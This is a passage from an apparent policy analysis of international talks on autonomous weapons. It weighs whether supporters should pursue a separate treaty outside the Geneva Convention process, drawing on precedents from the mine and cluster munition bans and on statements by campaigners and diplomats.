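Mines are covered by both the Convention and a separate treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan accepted the Convention's stricter limits of 1996, and most other countries went on to ban anti-personnel mines completely. A similar arrangement might work for autonomous weapons, with a modest protocol for the major powers and a ban on targeting people for all countries willing to accept one.

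Once many governments had their own ban on cluster munitions, they blocked a weaker protocol to the Convention in 2011. If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons leave the Geneva talks early, they may similarly lose interest in a modest agreement that would at least bind Russia and the United States. That risk is the best argument for giving the drafters until 2028, but armies may depend on these weapons by then, which is the argument for leaving now.

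### Who wants to leave the Convention

Campaigners are the most willing to pursue a treaty outside the Convention. Human Rights Watch has argued for a separate process since 2022. In its August briefing paper, Stop Killer Robots wrote that if some governments would not take part, those that "still value international law must undertake it nevertheless". Løvold reached the same conclusion after the November conference.

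Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the governments most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere if the Convention remains blocked. He noted that the November conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, and so could not review the Convention. But he expects the decision about a separate process to depend on how the drafting goes in 2027 and 2028, and on whether supporters have the political will.

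Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks, told Reuters in March 2026 that a breakaway treaty was a risk. Russia opposes any move to another forum, where it would lose its veto. Singapore's warning that a treaty needs the countries most able to build these weapons deserves more weight, because the absence of major weapons makers is a real weakness of the mine and nuclear bans. Supporters could best answer this warning by persuading a few countries that make advanced drones to join from the start.
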